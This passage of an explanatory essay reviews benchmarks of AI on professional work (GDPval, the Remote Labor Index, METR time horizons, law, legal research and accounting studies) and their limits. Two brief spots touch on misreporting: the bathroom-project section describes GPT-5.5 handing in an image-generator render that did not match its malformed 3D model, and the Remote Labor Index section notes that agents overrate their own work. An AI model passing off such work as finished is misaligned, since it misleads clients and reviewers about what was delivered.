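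Models won most often on tasks that take an expert under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. This fits the idea that each step adds a chance of error, since longer tasks have more steps.

Graders explained why they preferred one piece of work, and Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these reasons into types of failure. The table adds up their detailed categories and shows the share of each model's attempts with each type of failure.

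| Type of failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing or wrong items, against the instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver a promised file. Factual errors look rare, but the table counts only those that graders noticed and gave as their reason. A grader with an hour may miss a wrong number deep in a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.1's failures in the table made up about 15% of its attempts, but it lost just over half of its comparisons, so many of its losses had no single obvious cause.

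OpenAI also asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing attempts were. The most common answer was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert preferred the model's work. OpenAI had only the losses rated again, so the results don't show how many of GPT-5's wins a second expert would have reversed.

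### Is the comparison fair?

Critics object that GDPval gives the model everything it needs. In most jobs, people spend part of their time finding out what the client wants and where the information is. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on shorter requests that averaged 42% of the original length and left out hints such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled to work out the missing context.

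OpenAI replies that experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as real ones. This answers part of the objection, but a real request can be just as short because the recipient already knows the client. For example, a tax adviser who has met the founder and his son-in-law doesn't need to be told about their quarrel.

The model also gets only one attempt and can't ask questions or receive comments. This could overstate its ability, because the test leaves out the conversations that take up much of an expert's week, or understate it, because the model doesn't get the corrections a colleague would give. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, an ability that a one-shot test can't measure.

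Graders may also reward documents that look good. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time with slides and 46% with PDFs, but only 14% with plain text, where design hardly matters. GPT-5 won 22% of the time with plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so the gap may have other causes.

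Rewarding presentation is reasonable because professionals care how their documents look, but it makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its files, for example by turning slides into images and looking for cut-off text. The prompt removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. Together with changes to the scaffold, it raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points without changing the model's knowledge of law or finance. Some of the rise from 48% to 85% could therefore come from better presentation, and the published scores don't show how much.

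The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. A grader who recognised the AI version could have marked it up or down.

About 5% of GDPval's tasks have become easier because they are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. This flaw is small, because even if models had gone from losing all of these tasks to winning all of them, the gain would be about five points, compared with a total rise of 37 since September 2025.

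The last objection concerns the judges. OpenAI built an automated judge and measured how closely it agreed with the expert graders. Each verdict counts as 1 if the judge prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the human expert's work. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the absolute difference between them. Agreement averaged 71% between two expert graders and 66% between the automated judge and an expert grader. Verdicts chosen by coin flip would average 50%.

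Experts often disagree with one another, and the automated judge agrees with them only slightly less often. Random disagreement has a limited effect on the average, because chance errors largely cancel out over the 1,980 verdicts each model received in the first round. A preference shared by all the judges would still bias the average. The automated judge ran on GPT-5 and agreed with the experts least on the work of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own writing. OpenAI therefore recommends human graders. GDPval-AA uses AI judges from three companies, which reduces this bias but does not remove any preference that AI models have in common.

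### Why 74% is not the share of work automated

Someone still has to check whether the model's attempts are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average public task costs $361 of an expert's time and that reviewing a model's attempt costs $86. Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the task by hand when the attempt isn't good enough, the average cost is about $87 plus the failure rate multiplied by $361.

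| Share of attempts good enough | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5 in 2025) | $307 | 15% |
| 74% | $181 | 50% |
| 85% | $141 | 61% |
| 100% | $87 | 76% |

At 74%, the firm saves half the cost, and an expert still spends an average of 109 minutes reviewing each attempt. At 100%, review makes up nearly all of the remaining cost.

The saving could be larger, because the $361 leaves out the reviews that firms often do of their own experts' work, and because many of GPT-5's losing attempts were good enough to use. It could also be smaller, because the calculation ignores mistakes that the reviewer misses. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons and 3% of those losing attempts were catastrophic, almost 2% of all its work was catastrophic. If each catastrophic attempt cost $20,000, as in the tax plan example, a firm that skipped the review would lose about $360 per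 task on average, roughly the cost of the expert's time.

An average score also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A model could score 74% by always matching the expert on 74% of the tasks and never on the others. A firm that knew which tasks the model handled reliably could then hand those over without any review. A model that matched the expert about three times out of four on every task would get the same score, but an expert would have to check all of its work. The tax adviser's situation depends on which of these is closer to the truth.

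The 74% also applies only to the tasks in the sample. The public tasks touch about 14% of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the GDPval paper counts, and OpenAI had already excluded work that depends on conversation or tacit knowledge. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even a model with a perfect score would change how professionals work without replacing them. Professionals would spend less time producing documents and more planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

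### Most work has no benchmark

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows how much work such tests leave out. Mercor recruits experts for AI developers and makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps. Mercor took 29 benchmarks in which agents do economically useful work and had an AI model match each prompt to tasks in O*NET. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it.

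By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, in 208 of 923 occupations. On average, a covered occupation has four or five covered tasks out of about twenty. The covered occupations include 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

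These figures probably understate what researchers have tested. Mercor's list of benchmarks is incomplete, and it leaves out any benchmark that the best models have saturated, which removes some of the tasks AI does best. Many of the uncovered hours also go to physical work, which a test on a computer can't measure. Nobody knows how well models do the uncovered work, so a lack of coverage isn't evidence that they do it badly.

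Benchmark makers have concentrated on occupations with large total pay. Their benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but include very few tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about one of the narrow claim's main predictions, that clerical jobs like these will change first.

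## Remote Labor Index: design and other freelance projects

GDPval consists mostly of office documents, while the Remote Labor Index covers work by designers, architects and video producers, such as a 3D model of a ring or an advertisement timed to a voice-over. The Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit) and the data company Scale AI created the benchmark. Its main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent. By November 2026 the best rate was 41.3%.

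### Projects that freelancers had already sold

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and paid them $41 on average for a copy of a past project. Each project includes the brief, the client's files, the finished work, and the hours and price the freelancer reported. The researchers collected 550 projects and discarded more than half. The final 240 cover 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. A few dozen of them came from outside Upwork's categories or from other websites. The researchers keep all but ten private so that developers can't train models on them.

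The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. A few very large projects raise both averages, but the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. By comparison, GDPval's median public task takes five hours. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, so the expert baseline is ordinary paid work by experienced people, not the best work in the field.

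Most of these projects are niche tasks, because each was made for one client's particular needs, and many need an expert. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and they checked that the brief and files contained everything needed to finish the job. Real clients may realise what they want only after rejecting a first draft. The index therefore tests whether AI can do unfamiliar skilled work, but not whether it can find out context that isn't written down.

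### How the judges decide

Three people judge each AI result independently, and the majority decides. They see the brief, the client's files, the professional's work and the AI's work, and give one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is also better overall.

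The automation rate is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The scale has no obvious rating for work that a client would accept but that is slightly worse than the professional's, which was the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing attempts in GDPval. The judges also know which version is the professional's, whereas GDPval's graders compared unlabelled files. Both differences probably make the index harder for AI. But judges spent an average of only 11.4 minutes per verdict, compared with more than an hour in GDPval, so they may miss some hidden faults.

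Judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence of how they handle borderline work, because nearly every result in 2025 was a clear failure. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would still agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves. They re-examined every AI result that the judges had passed, which guards against undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

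### From 6 projects to 99

The July 2026 scores below come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects out of 240.

| Model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
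| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Press reports in July gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1% instead of 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model when the Center for AI Safety had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 must have passed 35 of them, since 35 out of 218 is 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, the rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% equals 38 out of 240, so the judges most likely scored the missing projects afterwards and passed three.

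Anthropic published the 41.3% figure when it launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), both models fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

The narrow claim predicts low scores on niche expert tasks. That prediction looked right in October 2025 but looks much weaker now. Defenders of the narrow claim can reply that logos and product videos are common kinds of work with many examples online, even if each project is new. That reply comes close to accepting the wide claim, whose defenders say that nearly all niche work consists of familiar parts. The tax plan for the family firm also has familiar parts, but it depends on a fact missing from the brief, and the index can't show how models would handle that.

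Design also lacks the reliable measure of success that Acemoglu thinks models need to outperform people. As he would expect, scores on the index are far behind scores in mathematics, but they haven't levelled off. Hinchcliffe (2026), an analyst, estimates in his essay *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the best rate, now 41.3%, has doubled about every three months. That pace can't continue, because one more doubling would take the rate to 83% and a second would take it past 100%. He also warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that will disappear. Demand for freelance work is a separate question, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports shifts in it.

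### How much of the gain comes from the models?

The test conditions changed along with the models. The budget was initially $30 per project. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the standard budget was $50, and Fable 5 had $150 because its tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) cost more. Each agent had up to 24 hours and could use a powerful graphics processor and more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modelling. Anthropic's models ran in the Claude Code scaffold and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, with an added tool for looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

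The Center also added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent revises until the reviewer approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The announcement gives no score for an older model under the new conditions, so the rise from 4.17% for Opus 4.6 to 8.33% for Opus 4.8, or ten more projects, could come from the model, the conditions or both. There is a little evidence on scaffolds from 2025, when GPT-5 passed four projects in a scaffold that let it type commands and two in one that let it operate the screen. With so few passes, the difference could easily be chance.

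The later gains are easier to attribute to the models themselves, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same scaffold with the same tools. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. Its larger budget may explain part of the gap, although the Center chose both budgets so that few projects would reach the limit.

Fable 5.2 then more than doubled Fable 5.1's score, from 43 projects to 99. Anthropic cut the price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, so the same budget would buy 25% more text, which seems too small a change to explain the jump. Extra effort can't explain it either, because Fable 5.2 ran at high effort while the other models in the comparison ran at their highest setting.

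A better explanation may be that the model now does some of what the scaffold used to do. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as checking its own work and directing other agents in a loop to improve the result. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the 2025 failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites.

### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

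Many failures in 2025 were crude. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons judges wrote for about 400 verdicts and found that 46% of the AI results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent from one file to another. Some results had several faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes, or showed a house that looked different from one view to the next.

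The failures in July 2026 were subtler, as three projects from the Center for AI Safety show. Fable 5 produced the best AI result on each, but the Center says no client would have accepted any of the three results as finished work.

The first client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular, and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends. The designer had a photograph of the ring and a table of its measurements, and had to produce a new 3D model and realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were plain rounded shapes that the Center called low-effort. Jewellers often put V-shaped prongs over the points of a marquise stone because the points chip easily, so a jeweller would notice the fault, though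 a casual viewer might not.

Skyline Tree Services wanted an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds, in a flat, two-dimensional style, that explained how the company cares for trees and persuaded viewers to trust it. The only file supplied was a recorded voice-over, so the designer had to invent the characters, scenes and colours. Newer models produced smoother animation that followed the voice more closely. The Center doesn't name a particular fault in Fable 5's version, which suggests that the problem was overall quality, which the rubrics had failed to capture.

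Fable 5.2 may do better on such work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and getting a video with a twist ending from that single request. He saw creativity and judgement in the video, and thinks that the remaining gaps between AI and experts no longer come from simple errors. But his request left almost everything to the model, so it could make something it does well, whereas the tree company needed a particular message to fit a particular recording.

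The third client wanted to redesign a bathroom. The brief included a scan of the cadastral plan (the official drawing of the property), photographs and measurements. The client asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic renders. A wrong wall in the floor plan makes the layouts and renders wrong too. With each newer AI model, the plans became more accurate and the 3D models more detailed. Fable 5's were the best, but still not good enough.

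GPT-5.5's render of the bathroom looked good, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model itself had no surface textures, and its basic shapes were malformed. A client uses a render to decide whether to build a room, and a builder then works from the dimensions. A render that doesn't match the model is useless for both purposes, and it could be worse than an obvious failure because the client might not discover the problem until work has begun.

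### Why an automated judge overrated the new models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI agent. The agent opens the professional's work and the AI's work in real applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the agent's threshold until it passed about 3% of the work from four earlier models, close to the human judges' 3.3%, then used it to score two newer models.

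| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 15. At least 28 of the automated judge's passes, or about two-thirds, were therefore wrong by the human standard. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of its 45 passes were wrong.

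The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the faked render, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and rotate the model. Agents were still weak at using such software, so the AI judge was likely to miss the same faults as the agent that did the work. The judge had matched the human pass rate on earlier models, but those models often produced broken or childish work, which is easy to reject without opening every file. As newer models' work began to look professional, appearance became a poor guide to quality.

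The judge did rank the models in roughly the same order as the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). This supports using AI judges to compare models with one another, as GDPval-AA does, but not to estimate how often AI matches a professional.

The reviewing agent in the scaffold improves results even though the automated judge is unreliable. A reviewer can help by finding one real fault, even if it misses many others, whereas a judge must rule out every serious fault. Agents may have become better judges since July because their software skills are improving. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 83.5%. It is unknown whether this improvement is enough to catch a faked render.

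### What an attempt costs the client

If AI can't judge finished projects, a person has to review every attempt. The attempts also cost much more than in GDPval, where running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task. Suppose an attempt costs the full $150 that Fable 5 could spend, and the client hires a freelancer if it fails. Ignoring review time, the attempt saves money on average if the success rate multiplied by the freelancer's price is more than $150.

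If an attempt costs $150 and AI succeeds 41.3% of the time, using AI saves money on average only for projects priced above $363. An attempt at the average project ($633) saves the client about $111. An attempt at the median project ($200) loses about $67, and AI would need a 75% success rate to break even. These figures probably overstate the cost, since $150 was a limit that most projects didn't reach. At $50 an attempt, any project above $121 would be worth trying.

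The index has its own measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation. They take the cheapest successful method for each project, whether the professional or any of the AI agents, and add up the costs:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) / (total cost using professionals)

The formula treats a failed attempt as infinitely expensive, so it uses the professional's cost for that project and leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. It therefore measures the savings of a client who knows in advance which agent will succeed. Real clients don't know that, although they could learn from experience which fields to avoid. In 2025, most of the successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

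### Are longer projects harder for AI?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It records how long skilled people take on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are software work.

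The time horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original graph showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found some abilities still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that should take people far longer, because the old ones had become too short. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

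The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the time they had taken the freelancer and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This suggests that longer work isn't harder for AI in every field. The center concluded that a time horizon doesn't describe this kind of work.

The Center gives examples of tasks that are quick for a skilled person but beyond current models, such as transcribing recorded music or testing a game by playing it in real time. It also gives the example of digital art, which can take a person many hours because each part must be drawn by hand, but which a model finishes in minutes. In software, by contrast, errors add up over the steps of a long task, as they seem to in GDPval.

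However, length could matter within each field. In the invented figures below, a model does worse on long projects in both illustration and music. If most of the long projects are illustration, which the model does better, its overall success rate still rises with length.

| Invented figures | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in illustration | 30% | 20% |
| Success rate in music | 10% | 5% |
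| Share of projects that are illustration | 20% | 80% |
| Overall success rate | 14% | 17% |

The hours are also less precise than METR's, because the freelancers reported them afterward from memory or their own records. Errors in the hours would make any real effect of length look weaker. Even with these caveats, the time horizon is a poor measure of design work, because a client can learn more about whether AI can handle a project from its field than from its length.

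Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises researchers, engineers and businesspeople for sharing METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it measures software tasks. METR added tasks that require judgement in its November update, and models did worse on these than on coding. Newsroom America links the gap to training. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is straightforward in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, and the same should apply to an advertisement that has to win viewers' trust.

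In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI for METR to use, but METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can still improve at work that is hard to score, as the index shows for design.

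## Blind tests against law professors, accountants and forecasters

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with one professional's work on each task, so neither shows how much professionals differ from one another. Researchers can measure this by giving the same items to AI models and a group of professionals. They have done so with law professors, accountants and professional forecasters, and the results range from a very large AI lead to a tie.

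### Sixteen professors answer students' questions

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract-law professors from 14 US law schools for *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a study led from Stanford. The professors all teach from the same casebook, a textbook of court decisions. Each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40 of them. Some are about what a court decided or what a rule means. Others involve applying the law to invented facts, such as whether the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz can claim a $10,000 prize if the person who offered it tries to withdraw the offer by bullhorn halfway through the race. The rest are about policy, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

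Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. Two AI systems answered all 40 questions. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model when the professors judged the answers in August 2025. The other was NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on the same model but looks up passages in documents, in this case the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words per answer, the average length of the professors' own sample answers.

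The professors then made 2,918 blind pairwise comparisons, picking the answer in each pair they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers. They couldn't call a tie, so two equally good sources would each win 50% of the time.

| | Comparisons won, AI against professors | Average share of judges who flagged an answer as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 3.4% |
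| NotebookLM | 74.8% | 3.6% |
| Professors, average | 24.7% | 12.1% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 3.0% to 51.2% | 1.0% to 39.8% |

"Harmful" means so poor that it would hinder a student's learning. Nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, so this flag is the study's closest equivalent to an error count. The judges decided quickly, taking about 45 seconds per comparison once they were used to the task, but they teach this material and would probably notice a misstated rule without looking it up.

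The professors' results varied far more than those of the two AI systems. One professor's answers won just over half of their comparisons with AI, while another's won 3%. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, each choosing them at least 56% of the time.

Salinas and colleagues chose law because good answers often depend on judgement, but only some of their questions do. The professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 as having a clear answer and ten as unsettled because the legal standard is vague or no clear rule exists. The AI advantage was about the same for every kind of question, and judges agreed most on the policy questions. This is some evidence that the legal profession shares a standard for good answers even when a question has no clear answer, and that the models have learned it.

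Gemini was about level with the best of the 16 professors and well ahead of the rest. This result is still compatible with Acemoglu's view that models learn such work by imitation. To test newer models, the researchers used an AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed with the majority of the professors as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and put every model above the average professor. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers checked the judge on answers from 2025 models, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index went wrong when newer models' work looked more professional.

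Length and layout alone don't explain why AI answers beat the human ones. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation had nearly twice the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read, by a standard formula, won less often, as did answers that used more questions and other teaching devices. Salinas and colleagues used these surface features to predict how often AI should win, and it won more often than predicted. Those features don't capture everything that makes prose persuasive.

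The three-minute time limit is a more serious problem. The instructions asked the professors to imagine a queue of students and a faculty meeting about to start. Answering that quickly without research is realistic for that situation, but it doesn't show how well a professor could answer with an afternoon to work on it. The professors said that 14 of their 153 answers concerned topics they don't teach or had to look up, and leaving those out barely changed the result.

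Access to the casebook didn't help the AI. NotebookLM, which had the casebook, won only 40% of its comparisons with plain Gemini, and 42% on questions whose answers are in the book. One explanation Salinas and colleagues offer is that the model already knew first-year contract law and that long documents mainly added noise.

### A student's question and a client's problem

In one of the 40 questions, Alan agrees to buy an imported sports car from a dealer for $35,000 and then backs out. The dealer pays $500 to list the car on an auction site and sells it for $30,000. The buyer immediately resells it for $40,000. What can the dealer recover from Alan? Under the usual resale rule, the dealer recovers the contract price minus the resale price, plus the cost of reselling, which comes to $5,500. The later $40,000 sale doesn't change that amount as long as the auction was commercially reasonable.

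A lawyer advising the dealer would first have to find out whether the dealer notified Alan before the auction, as the resale rule requires, whether the contract limits damages, whether Alan can pay, and whether the dealer wants to sue a customer over $5,500. In the student's question, some of these points are already settled and the others don't matter. Answering it is an expert task but also a common one, since students ask similar questions every year and the cases appear in many textbooks and outlines.

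The study also measured only the answers, not what students learn from them. A separate trial has tested how AI changes law students' own work. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says he doesn't advocate wholesale adoption of AI tutors but that blanket scepticism may be equally unwarranted.

### Lawyers against legal research tools

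Legal research is closer to what clients pay for. *VLAIR*, a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compares a group of lawyers with four AI products on 200 US legal research questions typical of private practice. Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage are made for lawyers, and the fourth product is ChatGPT. All four beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

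ChatGPT's result suggests that a small firm with unusual questions can use a general model instead of custom software. The test may have understated the products' abilities. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) points out that they received each question without examples or follow-up prompts.

The Vals report covers only products whose makers were willing to have their scores published, which could make legal AI tools as a group look better than they are. According to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*, some of the largest vendors stayed out, and at least one took part but then didn't want its results published. These omissions don't affect the comparison between ChatGPT and the lawyers.

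An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, had more mixed results. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* says that the lawyers came from Cognia Law, a legal services company, and that software did the grading. The seven tasks included extracting data, summarising documents and marking up contracts. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* lists four areas in which AI tools could outdo the lawyers, including data extraction, where the lawyers scored 71.1%. The best tool at putting events into a chronology, Harvey, only matched the lawyers' score of 80.2%.

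Drafting is harder to test than research because a contract has to suit a particular negotiation. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes RedlineBench, which has 140 tasks spread over three negotiations. An agent must return a Word document with tracked changes and comments, which is graded using expert-written rubrics that cover legal correctness, the client's commercial priorities and negotiating judgement. These tasks, like the corporate-law tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), are closer to a client's problem than the professors' questions are. But a rubric score doesn't show how a lawyer would have done on the same rubric, and people sometimes do much worse than the experts who wrote it.

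### Twelve accountants close the books

A month-end close is the work of putting a company's accounts in order at the end of each month. Accountants compare the books with bank statements and invoices, correct errors, record costs that the company owes but hasn't yet paid, and produce the month's figures. The work largely follows written rules, although it takes training.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. They completed four accounting closes without AI, each time searching a company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but models working alone scored 100%, which left no room for improvement, so the study compared unassisted accountants with AI instead.

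| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per rubric item met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Twenty perfect attempts in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable, but they don't prove that it never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 14% on these closes would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without a mistake.

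The accountants' cost per rubric item met was 49 times the model's, because they took longer and met fewer items. If they had met every item in the same time, their cost would have been roughly $3.80 per item, about 18 times the model's. Neither comparison includes the cost of review, and an accountant who overlooks a number when doing a close may also overlook it when checking one.

The models' lead over the accountants is recent. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Some cheaper models still score below the accountants.

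Barton doesn't conclude that accountants are replaceable. The study tested searching through files, attention to detail and following instructions closely, which are the parts of accounting that models do best. It left out client communication and knowing which questions to ask. The accountants also had no colleagues to consult and none of the knowledge that comes from closing the same firm's books for a year, such as which supplier always invoices late. Both they and the model were like temporary staff on their first day, but the model needs less help from colleagues to find a number in a folder.

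### When benchmark makers select tasks to defeat models

The accountants' low average is less surprising given that the people who wrote the tasks had expected junior accountants to score about 30% and mid-level ones about 55%. The study used simplified versions of tasks that the makers of the APEX-Accounting benchmark had designed to stump models. As the tasks got harder, they gained realistic requirements that were easy to miss, and overlooking one number could spoil much of the result. One task author said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

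Suppose a close contains six such traps, and missing any one makes the final table wrong. An accountant who spots each trap 85% of the time gets the table right about 38% of the time (0.85⁶). Spotting each trap 99% of the time raises that to about 94%. The study gave partial credit, which reduces this effect, but a modest difference in attention can still produce a large difference in score. In an office, a manager would often catch the mistake before it did harm.

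*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes the full benchmark. Forty-two accounting experts helped invent ten companies, each frozen at a month-end close, and the design included a register of every contradiction planted in the files. The requests are short, don't explain the method and seldom name the files. An agent has to find and read seven to eight files on average. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best score, meeting 56.4% of the rubric items on average. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. Most of the failures analysed in the three best models were reasoning errors, and a scaffold built for accounting work raised scores by only 1.2 points on average.

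By November 2026 the top score on the public leaderboard for Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* was 71.5%. The leaderboard now uses 100 tasks instead of 160, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. In one sample task, a fictional Philadelphia law firm pays some costs on its clients' behalf, and the agent must check whether the firm's ledger of these payments matches its general accounts. The sample attempt got credit for reporting both balances as $0.00 but not for the next item, the difference between them, which was also $0.00. Perhaps the agent left this out because it was obvious, and strict marking of this kind deducts points for omissions that a manager wouldn't care about.

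Mercor concludes that agents can't yet reliably close the books, which fits the scores. That doesn't mean accountants would do better on the same tasks. They averaged 37% on easier versions, with up to three hours for a close.

Choosing tasks that models fail also distorts scores through chance. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 200 tasks, it fails about 100 of them on the first attempt. If the benchmark maker keeps only those, the model's initial score on the new benchmark is 0%. On a second attempt it would score about 50%, although the model hasn't changed. Part of the rapid rise in scores after a benchmark's release may therefore come from this selection.

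Using a model to filter tasks also lowers that model's score more than its rivals' scores, because the rivals may fail on different tasks. Mercor warns of this effect for a medical benchmark whose examples were deliberately hard for OpenAI's models.

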